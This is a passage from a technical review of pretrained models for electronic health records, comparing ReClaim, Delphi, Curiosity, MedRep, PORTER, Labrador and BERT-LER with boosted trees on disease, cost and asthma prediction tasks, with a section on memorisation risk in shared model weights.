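The researchers did not try continued pretraining, which recovered the whole loss in Toronto and Boston. If it did the same at Columbia, the model would reach the local Mamba model's 0.75, which is still no better than the baseline. Continuing the pretraining of a stronger model would be more informative. MOTOR was the obvious candidate, but the researchers could not test its public weights because they did not know the units of the laboratory values in its pretraining data.

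### When the codes don't match

A code outside a pretrained model's vocabulary has no vector, so researchers must drop it, replace it with a marker for unknown codes or find a substitute. The Stanford model processed 51% fewer events than the local model in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston. In Pavia, Nicora and colleagues looked for equivalent or broader codes and found a match for 98% of the diagnosis codes but only 36% of the drug codes.

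The researchers in all three places converted their records to OMOP, a common format with its own identifiers for medical concepts, but this does not fully solve the problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedRep* that OMOP has separate identifiers for 100 mg aspirin as a tablet, a capsule and a solution, and another for one manufacturer's tablets. A model pretrained where doctors prescribe the tablets may therefore have no vector for the capsules.

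MedRep gives a model fixed vectors for 7.6 million OMOP concepts, replacing the ones it would otherwise learn for its codes. A language model writes a short description of each concept, and a smaller language model turns the description into a vector. Training on OMOP's graph of related concepts then refines the vectors, with a penalty that keeps them from losing the information from the descriptions. Two kinds of aspirin therefore have similar vectors from the start, even if one never occurred in pretraining.

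Kim and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned a BEHRT-style network on MIMIC-IV and applied it to the Stanford patients in EHRSHOT without further training. This is a harder test than those in Toronto and Pavia, where researchers trained the final predictor locally. With learned vectors, the average AUROC was 0.791 in Boston and 0.710 at Stanford. With MedRep it was 0.844 and 0.798, so the drop between hospitals shrank from 8.1 points to 4.6. Most of the gain at Stanford came from the descriptions, which reached 0.788 without the concept network. Kim and colleagues compared MedRep only with other versions of the same network, so it's unclear whether it would beat boosted trees.

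PORTER, by Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, also starts from descriptions but handles numbers separately. A fixed text encoder turns an event's name into a vector, h. For a test result, the model computes where the value lies in the laboratory's reference range:

r = (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

With a range of 4.0% to 5.6%, the invented patient's HbA1c of 7.4% gives r = 2.1, while any normal result lies between 0 and 1. A small network converts r into two further vectors, γ and β, and the event's final vector is

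(1 + γ) ⊙ h + β

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The name therefore determines what was measured, and the number adjusts the vector for how high or low the result was.

The researchers pretrained both PORTER and a model with an ordinary fixed vocabulary at the Toronto children's hospital. They fitted linear probes locally in every test.

| Model | Toronto, original names | Toronto, unfamiliar names | Boston |
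| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tokens | 0.884 | Not usable | 0.810 |
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random vectors for names | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Ordinary tokens, pretrained on the target data | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

In the second column, the patients, outcomes and dates stay the same, but the event names come from the hospital's own system, which shares only two descriptions with the pretraining data. PORTER reached 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on those names, or 93% when both are measured as gains over random guessing (0.5). Replacing the names with random vectors still gave an AUROC of 0.780, presumably because the probe could use test values, timing and any local patterns it learned from the labels. The text encoder added the other 7 points.

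In Boston, the ordinary model had to drop 69% of events, partly because each token combined a code with a value range and both had to match. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that such combined tokens improve accuracy, but they also make events at another hospital more likely to be dropped.

PORTER dropped no events and gained 1.3 points, about a third of the gap to a model pretrained in Boston. Most of the loss therefore remained even though every event had a vector. Imperfect descriptions may explain some of it, but differences between Toronto's children and Boston's adults probably explain much of the rest. Better handling of codes makes a model easier to move to another hospital, but it can't make up for patients and treatments missing from the pretraining data.

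### What shared weights may reveal

Hospitals can share a model's weights without exchanging patient records, but a model can memorise parts of its training data. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation in EHRMamba2, a model that generates patient histories. They could compare its output with the real records because its training data, MIMIC-IV, is available to researchers.

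The model revealed little about sensitive diagnoses, such as infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness, when given only a patient's age, but it predicted them better with more of the record, reaching an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 after 50 codes. A good model should predict some diagnoses from related test results, so this improvement alone isn't evidence of memorisation. To check for memorisation, the researchers changed only the patient's age in the record. In the examples they show, the predictions stayed similar for nearby ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern.

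Attempts to determine whether a patient had been in the training data had no significant success, and attempts to recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's vectors did no better than chance. The second result is only partly reassuring, because histories generated by the same model did predict those diagnoses. The vectors probably contained useful information that this test failed to extract.

Averages can also hide a leak that affects only a few people. Tonekaboni and colleagues advise particular caution with patients who have rare diagnoses or are over 85, because they are easier to identify even in records without names. In tests with rare codes, two psychiatric diagnoses led the model to predict sensitive conditions with high probability, although those codes are strong clues to those conditions. The study covers one model, so a hospital that releases a different one would need to run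 such tests on its own training data. Guo and colleagues recommend removing identifying details before pretraining, obtaining patients' consent and giving the weights only to accredited users.

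## ReClaim: pretraining on nationwide US insurance claims

Ma and colleagues introduced ReClaim in May 2026. They pretrained it on the claims of 118 million Americans, more than twice as many people as the claims version of MOTOR. Even at that scale, the pretrained model predicted new diseases less well than boosted trees. It did better than the trees only after a second stage, in which the researchers trained it to list the new diagnoses of 100,000 people.

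### Monthly tokens for time and cost

The data come from MarketScan, the claims database that Rasmy and colleagues used to test Med-BERT. It holds 43.8 billion records from more than 200 million people in commercial, Medicare and Medicaid plans. Ma and colleagues kept the roughly 120 million people with drug coverage and at least 180 days of enrolment. They set aside two groups of a million people for testing and pretrained on the rest, using claims up to the end of 2022. The average person has 45 months of records and 517 tokens.

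ReClaim groups claims by calendar month because billing dates are often imprecise. In a test with the smallest model, monthly grouping gave an average AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.603 for weekly and 0.597 for daily grouping. It also shortened the sequences. The tokens for elapsed months and new years turn the invented patient's gap between October 2020 and March 2022 into "three months", "new year", "twelve months", "new year", "two months". Other tokens mark the start and end of each enrolment, to distinguish a year without care from a year without insurance.

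The total payments for each type of claim in a month are also rounded to one significant digit and turned into a token. For example, any total from $1,500 to $2,499 becomes 2 × 10³. About 100 tokens cover every possible amount this way.

The original codes would have required a vocabulary of more than 180,000 tokens. Ma and colleagues reduced it to about 20,900 by splitting each diagnosis code into parts (E11.9 becomes E11 and 9) and replacing drug products with their active ingredients. This keeps rare diagnoses in the input, whereas the Japanese model dropped them.

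The researchers trained transformers with 140 million, 700 million and 1.7 billion parameters from random weights, using next-code prediction on all these tokens.

### Delphi, Curiosity and simulated futures

A network trained this way can generate a possible future for a patient, one token at a time. Two earlier models, Delphi and Curiosity, make predictions from such futures, and Ma and colleagues drew on both.

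Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank. It has only 2.2 million parameters. Its input is each person's first diagnosis of every disease, with the age at diagnosis, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. From these it estimates a rate λₖ for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The waiting time until the next event follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 / Σλₖ, and the probability that disease k comes next is

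λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ

If a person's disease rates add up to 0.5 per year and heart failure contributes 0.04 per year, the expected wait until the next disease is two years, and the probability that it is heart failure is 8%. Repeatedly drawing a wait and a disease and adding them to the history simulates a whole life.

Delphi-2M ranked people of the same age and sex with an average AUROC of about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Its simulations of individual people are much less reliable. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated each person's future from age 60, about 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% when they used only age and sex. After 20 years, less than 14% were correct.

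Delphi-2M also learned how UK Biobank collected its data. Some participants have no linked hospital records, and for diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicts rates about ten times as high in people with other hospital diagnoses as in people without them. Illness may explain part of that difference, but the availability of records probably contributes too. In *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah recommend checking generative models for this kind of shortcut and treating their timelines as simulations rather than predictions.

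Curiosity is a series of models from Epic, the health record software company. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* describes the first three, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on data from 118 million patients. To predict a disease within two years, the researchers generated 60 futures per patient and calculated

risk = futures with the disease / (futures with the disease + futures that reach two years without it)

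If 3 futures contain the disease, 47 reach two years without it and 10 run out of tokens first, the estimated risk is 3/50 = 6%.

The method has trouble with rare diseases because, with 60 futures, the smallest risk it can estimate above zero is about 1.7%. A patient with a true risk of 1% has a 55% chance of getting an estimate of exactly zero, and one with a true risk of 3% has a 16% chance. Many patients therefore tie at the bottom of the ranking. This probably explains why, for six new diseases that each affected under 1.5% of patients, the largest model had a higher AUPRC than the best supervised model on all six but a higher AUROC on only one. Ties at zero matter less for AUPRC, which depends mostly on the patients at the top of the ranking.

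Curiosity models generally improved with size, and the largest matched or beat supervised models on most of 78 tasks without any training on those tasks. The supervised model was usually XGBoost, trained on code counts from up to 5 million patients, and it generally outperformed a transformer trained from scratch. But XGBoost beat Curiosity at predicting heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.

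The latest version suggests that size now adds little for new diseases. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) increased the model to 4.3 billion parameters. AUROC rose by 0.2% to 1.9% for five new diseases and fell by 1.7% for asthma. Errors in predicted laboratory values fell by 18% to 46%, but size may not be the reason, because the new model also divides test results more finely and receives more kinds of data. After changing the data and improving the training procedure, Nagarathnam and colleagues also revised the best ratio of training tokens to parameters from about 1,000 to 75, so estimates of how large a medical model should be depend heavily on how it is trained.

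### Teaching the model to list new diagnoses

Simulation is slow, and Ma and colleagues wanted a risk score from a single pass through the network. They obtained it by post-training, which means further training of a pretrained model for a particular purpose. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it covered all diseases at once and added no output layer. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of 100,000 people from the pretraining data.
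2. Choose a random point in each person's history, after at least two months of records, and insert an instruction token there.
3. Keep everything before the instruction. Of what comes after it, keep only the diagnoses that are new to the person.
4. Continue next-code prediction on the shortened sequences, but count only the errors made after the instruction.

If the instruction falls at the end of 2020 in the invented patient's history, the correct continuation is chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The electrocardiogram, the costs and the elapsed months are gone. With x for the history and instruction and y₁, y₂, … for the new diagnoses, the loss is

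L = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The labels come directly from the claims, but the filter for new diagnoses may have been looser than described. In the paper's worked example, type 2 diabetes appears in the history and then twice more among the diagnoses counted as new.

To make a prediction, the researchers place the instruction at the end of a patient's history. The network's score for each diagnosis as the next token serves as the patient's risk score for that disease. One pass therefore produces scores for ranking patients on more than 1,000 diseases, and patients don't tie just because simulations produced no events for them.

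### Pretraining alone loses to the trees

The main test covered 1,208 diseases in a million people who weren't in the pretraining data. For each disease, Ma and colleagues gave the models only the records from at least a year before the first diagnosis. They compared people who developed the disease with others of the same sex and ten-year age group, as Shmatko and colleagues had done. A model can't raise its score here by predicting more heart failure in old age, so the scores are lower than ordinary AUROCs would be.

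The researchers trained a separate LightGBM model for each disease on code counts and demographics from 5 million people. They also retrained Delphi on the MarketScan data.

| Model | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| ReClaim, 140 million parameters, pretraining only | 0.605 |
| ReClaim, 700 million, pretraining only | 0.610 |
| ReClaim, 1.7 billion, pretraining only | 0.618 |
| Boosted trees | 0.663 |
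| Delphi | 0.694 |
| ReClaim, 1.7 billion, post-trained | 0.756 |

Making the network twelve times larger added 1.3 points. Post-training, which changed the training task and took little compute, added 13.8 points and improved the score for 97.9% of the diseases. The Japanese study also found limits to the benefit of size.

One reason is that pretraining on claims teaches the network much besides disease. Only 37% of ReClaim's tokens are diagnoses, and many of those repeat earlier ones. The other tokens are mostly procedures, drugs, time and costs. In the paper's example, a time token follows every cost token, so a well-trained network should give every disease a tiny probability right after a cost token. Pretraining doesn't require those tiny probabilities to rank patients correctly by their disease risk over the coming years.

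Delphi's result supports this explanation. It had no post-training and received only diagnoses and demographics, yet it beat the largest pretrained ReClaim by 7.6 points. Because its format records each disease only once, Delphi learns to predict only new diagnoses. Its pretraining task was therefore close to the test task, much as pretraining on heart events suited the doxorubicin patients at Stanford.

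The 0.618 may understate what ReClaim learned in pretraining. Ma and colleagues describe only one way to obtain a disease score, and it uses the instruction token, which did not appear in pretraining. A linear probe or simulated futures might have done better. Curiosity's simulations can compete with boosted trees after pretraining alone.

How a prediction is obtained from a pretrained model matters, because the codes ranked below the most likely one can also hold useful information. Redekop, Wang and colleagues (*Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, 2025) pretrained a model on data from 2.4 million patients in Los Angeles and used its forecasts of upcoming codes without further training. When they counted only the most likely code at each step, the model identified 5.7% of the patients who developed heart failure within three months and falsely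 flagged 0.16% of the others. When they counted the 20 most likely codes, it identified 53.6% and falsely flagged 10.3%.

Another option is to pretrain the network on such questions. *EveryQuery*, by Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, gives the network a patient's history, a code and a time window, and trains it to answer directly. This avoids generating possible futures, which the researchers say takes a lot of compute and is too noisy for rare events.

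ReClaim's results also don't show how much pretraining contributed to the final 0.756, because Ma and colleagues didn't post-train the same network from random weights. A 1.7-billion-parameter network would probably learn little from 100,000 people without pretraining, but the instruction format could produce labels for all 118 million people. Training the network on those labels from random weights would show whether ordinary next-code prediction was necessary.

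### Rare diseases

ReClaim beat the trees by an average of 16.9 points on 437 diseases that affect fewer than 5 in 10,000 people, compared with 9.2 points across all diseases. Its lead over Delphi was 7.1 points on these rare diseases, only slightly more than the overall 6.2. ReClaim did about equally well on rare and common diseases, so its lead over the trees grew mostly because the trees did worse on the rare ones.

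This part of the main test is the most relevant to small cohorts. At that prevalence, the 100,000 people used for post-training would include fewer than about 50 with the disease, while the 5 million used to train the LightGBM models could include up to 2,500. ReClaim ranked patients better than LightGBM with perhaps a fiftieth of the labelled cases. It could also learn from related diseases, because one network predicts them all, whereas each LightGBM model was trained on the labels for only one.

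The comparison would be more convincing with stronger tree models. Their inputs were plain code counts, without the time windows that helped on EHRSHOT, and the paper doesn't describe any tuning. At Columbia, the pretrained models had only a small lead over stronger count baselines on two rare outcomes.

Post-training made predictions worse for 25 of the 1,208 diseases, and most of those 25 were extremely rare. For cancer of the windpipe, which only 6 people in the post-training sample had, AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.684. But the test included only 30 cases, so that drop could easily be due to chance.

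### The trees' collapse after 2022

Ma and colleagues repeated the test on diagnoses from 2023 onwards, giving the models only earlier records. They also applied the models, without further training, to EHRSHOT and to 113,590 patients of Yale New Haven Health, a group of five hospitals.

| Test | Diseases | ReClaim | Delphi | Boosted trees | Diseases where ReClaim beat Delphi | Diseases where ReClaim beat the trees |
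| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims, to 2022 | 1,208 | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.663 | 92.0% | 79.9% |
| Claims, from 2023 | 1,131 | 0.679 | 0.630 | 0.504 | 77.0% | 95.8% |
| Stanford (EHRSHOT) | 1,024 | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.647 | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| Yale | 1,149 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.638 | 62.9% | 59.3% |

The trees did no better than chance on the claims from 2023 onwards. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that ReClaim holds up better over time, but they don't explain why the trees failed.

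Changes in medicine probably did not cause this drop. In the Stanford study of later years, the count baseline lost about 8% of its AUROC on its worst task, while the trees here lost 24% almost immediately. Yet the trees still worked at Stanford and Yale, where the records came from hospitals instead of insurers and the patients were sicker. Boosted trees also forecast costs well for people in the same held-out group after 2022.

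A fault in this test therefore seems more likely. For example, the researchers might have counted codes over a different period than in training, or matched some columns to the wrong codes. Until the cause is known, the 17.5-point lead over the trees is weak evidence of how well ReClaim handles change. The comparison with Delphi is more informative. Both transformers lost accuracy over time, but ReClaim lost slightly more, so its lead shrank from 6.2 to 4.9 points.

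### Hospital records and longer horizons

The hospital tests are demanding because ReClaim was trained only on claims. Hospital records have no payments, so the researchers marked every cost as missing. ReClaim still had the highest average AUROC at both sites.

It did better on average, but the trees did at least as well on about 35% of the diseases at Stanford and 41% at Yale. At Stanford, much of this could be chance, because the median disease affects only about 22 of the 5,845 patients. At Yale, the median disease affects about 220 patients, so chance explains less of the result there.

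All the models in these comparisons were trained on claims data. A hospital with enough patients would train tree-based models on its own records, including medical test results, and neither comparison shows whether ReClaim would beat those models. Ma and colleagues also didn't compare ReClaim with CLMBR-T or MOTOR.

ReClaim's predictions were much less accurate further ahead of the diagnosis. Its average AUROC was 0.810 with records up to one month before the diagnosis, 0.773 at six months, 0.756 at a year and 0.611 at five years. The one-month figure may partly reflect diseases that doctors were already investigating. Short histories probably lowered the five-year figure. The average person has less than four years of records, and even someone with six or seven years would have only one or two left to predict from.

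Accuracy also varied by type of disease, from 0.724 for eye diseases to 0.820 for mental disorders. Conditions that involve frequent visits and prescriptions generate more claims data than those diagnosed by an examination or a scan. ReClaim's scores only rank patients, and Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the scores could be converted into well-calibrated risks.

### Forecasting next year's costs

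Pretraining alone was more useful for predicting costs. Ma and colleagues generated 20 futures per person with the pretrained model and added up the cost tokens for the following year. They compared the result with predictions from LightGBM, which used diagnoses, drugs, demographics and the previous year's total cost. They also used both models to identify people whose care would cost more than $30,000, roughly the most expensive 5%.

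| Measure | Trees, to 2022 | ReClaim, to 2022 | Trees, from 2023 | ReClaim, from 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.284 | 0.365 | 0.335 | 0.451 |
| Average error | $5,871 | $4,982 | $7,881 | $7,293 |
| High-cost patients, precision | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.627 | 0.670 |
| High-cost patients, recall | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.376 | 0.455 |

Even the smallest ReClaim model explained more of the variation in costs than the tree-based models did, with an R² of 0.342 up to 2022 and 0.432 afterwards. It needed no post-training, presumably because it had already learned to predict cost tokens during pretraining. Many costs also recur from month to month, which makes next-code prediction good preparation for predicting costs.

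The inputs also favoured ReClaim, which had procedures and monthly spending, while the trees had only total spending for the previous year. Giving the trees monthly costs and procedure counts might close part of the gap. ReClaim's low recall also matters for an insurer looking for patients who need extra support. After 2022, the model still missed more than half of the people who went on to cost over $30,000.

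### A drug comparison in 7,246 people

In the last experiment, Ma and colleagues wanted to compare psychiatric outcomes in people with type 2 diabetes who started one of three kinds of drug: GLP-1 receptor agonists, SGLT-2 inhibitors or DPP-4 inhibitors. Only 7,246 of the million people in the second held-out group qualified, far fewer than in the earlier experiments.

Doctors don't prescribe these drugs at random. If healthier patients tend to get GLP-1 drugs, they will have better outcomes even if the drugs make no difference, a problem called confounding. To reduce it, researchers often estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability that someone with their characteristics receives one drug instead of the other. They then match each person on the first drug with someone on the second who has a similar score, and compare outcomes between the matched groups.

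Ma and colleagues estimated the score with a logistic regression on age, sex, medical conditions and types of medication. They then added ReClaim's embedding, the vector the network computes from a patient's history before treatment. The embedding might capture differences that the list of conditions leaves out, such as how often someone sees a doctor.

To measure the remaining bias, they used negative control outcomes, which the drugs should not affect, such as ingrown toenails, sprained ankles and impacted earwax. If two groups are comparable, each of these should be equally common in both, apart from chance. If people on one drug have consistently fewer of these problems, the groups differ in some way that the matching missed, and comparisons of depression are probably biased too.

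The researchers summarised the bias as the expected absolute systematic error (EASE). They fitted a distribution to the errors across the negative controls, and EASE is the average size of an error drawn from it. On the logarithmic scale normally used for this measure, an EASE of 0.16 means that systematic error typically puts a comparison off by a factor of e^0.16 = 1.17, or about 17%, in addition to any random error.

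| Comparison | No embedding | Delphi's embedding | ReClaim's embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLP-1 and DPP-4 drugs | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| GLP-1 and SGLT-2 drugs | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SGLT-2 and DPP-4 drugs | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

ReClaim's embedding cut the measured bias by at least half in every comparison, while Delphi's barely changed it. Delphi received only diagnoses, so ReClaim's advantage may come from its data on drugs, procedures and costs.

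The apparent benefit of GLP-1 drugs for depression disappeared with ReClaim's embedding. With the usual characteristics, 168 of 1,115 people on GLP-1 drugs had depression recorded, compared with 190 of 1,115 on DPP-4 drugs, a ratio of 0.88. With the embedding, the counts were 169 of 927 and 166 of 927, a ratio of 1.02. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1.

The matched groups also became 17% smaller. A better propensity score shows that some patients have no real counterpart on the other drug, so matching leaves them out. This usually improves the comparison, but the result applies to fewer people.

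The experiment is promising for small studies because training the network requires no labelled outcomes, and the embedding only adds columns to a logistic regression. But the evidence is limited. Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals for EASE, and with about 1,000 to 2,000 people per group, many of the negative controls must have had few cases. Some of the controls are also doubtful, such as flatulence, which GLP-1 drugs could well affect because they slow digestion.

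The experiment also lacks a count baseline. Ma and colleagues could have given the propensity model counts of every diagnosis, drug and procedure code, along with past costs. If that reduced the bias as much as the embedding did, researchers could get the same benefit without a pretrained network.

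## BERT-LER: predicting and explaining asthma outcomes

ReClaim learned from claims but not test results. Du, Adamek and colleagues at Sanofi and Carnegie Mellon University included test results in BERT-LER, a model of health records that they described in August 2026. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, they report that it predicted worsening asthma somewhat better than boosted trees. They also used an attribution method to find which items in a record raised the predicted risk. They didn't train the same network without pretraining, so it's unclear from the study how much pretraining contributed.

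### A test and its result in one position

The records come from TriNetX Dataworks, a US database of about 75 million patients. Du and colleagues used roughly half of the patients for masked-code prediction, keeping only those with at least two events a year apart, and set the other half aside for the asthma study. The network has 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 153,500 codes, including 4,680 for laboratory tests and other measurements.

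The researchers divided each test's results into ten percentile bands. A result enters the network as the sum of two vectors, one for the test and one for the band. If the invented patient's HbA1c of 7.4% falls in the top tenth, the input is the HbA1c vector plus the vector for band 10. Every test shares the same ten band vectors, so the network needs 4,690 vectors for all possible results. CLMBR's method, which uses a separate token for each combination of test and band, would need 46,800 here.

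The drawback of this saving, which the researchers acknowledge, is that later layers have to learn what a high result means for each test. The same was true of the separate tokens for test and range that did worse in the Toronto experiments. BERT-LER at least puts the test and range in the same position, but no one has compared its method directly with combined tokens.

The masking also makes less use of the results than it could. When the network must predict a hidden test, it still receives the band. Only tests have a band, so the network can tell that the hidden code is a test, which narrows the choice from 153,500 codes to 4,680. Because the band is never hidden, pretraining never requires the network to predict a result.

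### Labrador: pretraining on test results alone

An earlier model, *Labrador* (Bellamy, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), did have to predict test results. It was a transformer pretrained on 100 million results from MIMIC-IV, with no diagnoses or drugs. The researchers converted each result to its percentile, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and kept that number instead of sorting it into bands. The model received all the tests a doctor had ordered at one time, with one hidden, and predicted which test was hidden and its result.

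The network learned this task well. When the researchers hid results in new patients' records, its estimates had a squared correlation above 0.8 with the true values. They then fine-tuned it on four outcomes and compared it with XGBoost and with the same network started from random weights. The table shows the average error over five runs, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

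| Task | XGBoost | Labrador, pretrained | Labrador, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death from sepsis | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.408 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 0.918 | 0.978 | 0.928 |
| COVID-19 diagnosis | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.441 |
| Alcohol consumption | 10.84 | 7.11 | 7.53 |

Pretraining reduced Labrador's error by 2% to 6% on three tasks and increased it on the fourth. XGBoost still did slightly better on the three diagnosis and mortality tasks. Labrador beat the conventional models only on alcohol consumption, the smallest dataset. Labrador with random weights also beat the best conventional model there, a random forest with an error of 9.65, so most of the advantage came from the network's design.

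Bellamy and colleagues also pretrained an ordinary BERT on results sorted into ten bands. It did worse than Labrador on all four tasks, and on three of them it did worse with pretraining than with random weights.

They suggest several reasons for the weak results. Laboratory tests may not contain enough information about a patient. The pretraining task may also have been too easy, since the network had to predict only one test per order, or about 5% of the results. They couldn't hide more than one because tests ordered together have no sequence, so the network couldn't tell two hidden tests apart. The input was also a single set of tests, so the network couldn't learn how a patient's results change over months. They recommend combining test results with diagnoses, procedures and drugs, which BERT-LER does.

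### Scores on the Stanford benchmark

Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-LER on 14 of the 15 EHRSHOT tasks, leaving out chest X-rays. They first had to translate Stanford's codes into BERT-LER's vocabulary. They also tested a version whose input included which tests had been done but not the results. The table shows AUROC, with averages calculated from the individual task scores.

| Task | BERT-LER | BERT-LER without results | CLMBR |
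| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anaemia | 0.910 | 0.787 | 0.891 |
| High potassium | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Low blood sugar | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Low sodium (hyponatraemia) | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.733 |
| Low platelets | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.783 |
| Average of the five laboratory tasks | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| Average of six new diagnoses | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Average of three hospital tasks | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

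BERT-LER scored higher than CLMBR on all five laboratory tasks, but more than half of its average lead came from the low-sodium task. The two models mostly tied on the diagnosis tasks. The paper reports a significant improvement for lupus, at 0.81 against 0.69, but the two confidence intervals overlap and only 19 patients in the test set developed the disease.

Including the results raised the score for low sodium by 17 points and the average for the laboratory tasks by 10. They added less than a point for low platelets, where past platelet counts should also help, and the paper doesn't explain why.

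BERT-LER's lead over CLMBR is less certain than it appears in the table. When Hegselmann and colleagues ran CLMBR on the same five tasks, it averaged 0.832, slightly more than BERT-LER. The two papers' CLMBR scores are much closer on the hospital tasks, so something about the laboratory tasks must differ, but it isn't clear what.

The training method may also have favoured BERT-LER. Du and colleagues adjusted all of its weights, whereas the *EHRSHOT* protocol fits only a linear probe on CLMBR. This may limit CLMBR most on the laboratory tasks, where labels are plentiful. The difference in training alone could let BERT-LER win on those tasks and tie elsewhere, even if neither pretrained model were better.

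Boosted trees do just as well on these tasks. Adding the results raised BERT-LER's average from 0.727 to 0.829, and richer inputs had similarly raised the average for Hegselmann and colleagues' trees from 0.728 to 0.841.

### Three asthma tasks

The asthma study is closer to how a drug company or clinic might use such a model. Du and colleagues selected adults with mild to moderate asthma and used their records up to 1 January 2018 to predict which of three categories each patient would fall into over the following year. An exacerbation meant a hospital admission or emergency visit for asthma, or a course of steroid tablets or injections. Symptoms without an exacerbation included a step up in treatment, six or more prescriptions for a reliever inhaler, or two or more outpatient visits with an asthma code. All other patients counted as controlled.

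The first task was to predict which patients with controlled asthma would lose control, meaning they would have symptoms or an exacerbation. The second was to predict which of the three categories the same patients would fall into. The third was to predict exacerbations in patients who already had symptoms.

| | Loss of control and three-way task | Exacerbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training patients | 19,575 | 50,438 |
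| Validation patients | 4,143 | 10,748 |
| Test patients | 4,108 | 10,859 |
| Test patients with the outcome | 1,636 (40%) | 1,085 (10%) |

These are large cohorts, so the study says little about what a hospital could do with a few hundred patients.

The count-based models also used the test results, with a separate count for each combination of test and band. This makes the comparison fairer than many earlier ones, although the counts appear to have had no time windows. Du and colleagues also pretrained a version of Med-BERT on the same database, using only diagnoses and demographics.

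| Model | Loss of control, AUROC | Loss of control, AUPRC | Three-way, AUROC | Exacerbation, AUROC | Exacerbation, AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-LER | 0.682 | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.724 | 0.232 |
| BERT-LER without results | 0.676 | 0.586 | 0.649 | 0.706 | 0.213 |
| XGBoost on counts | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.204 |
| Med-BERT, diagnoses only | 0.622 | 0.509 | 0.606 | 0.665 | 0.183 |
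| Logistic regression on counts | 0.594 | 0.482 | 0.603 | 0.666 | 0.180 |
| RETAIN (recurrent network) | 0.593 | 0.476 | 0.544 | 0.650 | 0.170 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.398 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

BERT-LER did best on every task. It beat boosted trees by about 3.5 points of AUROC for loss of control and for exacerbations, but by only about 1 point on the three-way task, which is within the margin of error. The diagnosis-only Med-BERT scored below the trees on all three tasks, despite pretraining on tens of millions of patients. For exacerbations, adding drugs, procedures and which tests were done raised its AUROC by 4.1 points, and adding the test results raised it by another 1.8. The added inputs therefore made a larger difference, 5.9 points in total, than the 3.6-point gap between BERT-LER and the trees.

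The lead over the tree models may not come from pretraining. A transformer trained from scratch on 50,438 patients might also beat them, as one did on Sun and colleagues' US claims, because it can use the order and timing of events.

### What the scores would mean in a clinic

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with asthma symptoms, 100 of whom will have an exacerbation, and a nurse who can call 100 people. If the risk scores of patients who will and won't have an exacerbation follow bell curves of equal width, BERT-LER's list would include about 28 of the 100 who will, the trees' list about 25 and a random list 10. (The same assumption gives an AUPRC of about 0.25, close to the reported 0.232.) The calls might be worthwhile if they are cheap and harmless. But 72 people on BERT-LER's list wouldn't have an exacerbation, and the list would miss 72 who would, so the score isn't a safe way to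 decide who doesn't need attention.

The clinic also couldn't treat the predicted risks as actual probabilities, because Du and colleagues trained on equal numbers of patients from each class and don't report calibration. Without a correction, a predicted exacerbation risk of 60% would correspond to a true risk of about 14%.

The study also excluded patients who died or started a biological drug for severe asthma during the follow-up year, although a doctor making a prediction on 1 January can't know who those patients will be. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the cohort towards milder cases.

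### How integrated gradients works

To explain the predictions, Du and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares a patient's input x with a neutral baseline x′ and divides the difference between the two predictions among the inputs. If F is the model's prediction, the attribution for input i is

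IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient. At each point, the gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in input i. The method averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in input i.

Take an invented asthma model with two inputs. Let x₁ be 1 if a patient uses a reliever inhaler and x₂ be 1 if a blood test shows many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The predicted risk is

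F = 0.1 + 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₁x₂

so the blood test matters only for patients who use the inhaler. For a patient with both, F is 0.6. The baseline has neither, with a risk of 0.1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain. On the straight line, x₁ and x₂ both equal α.

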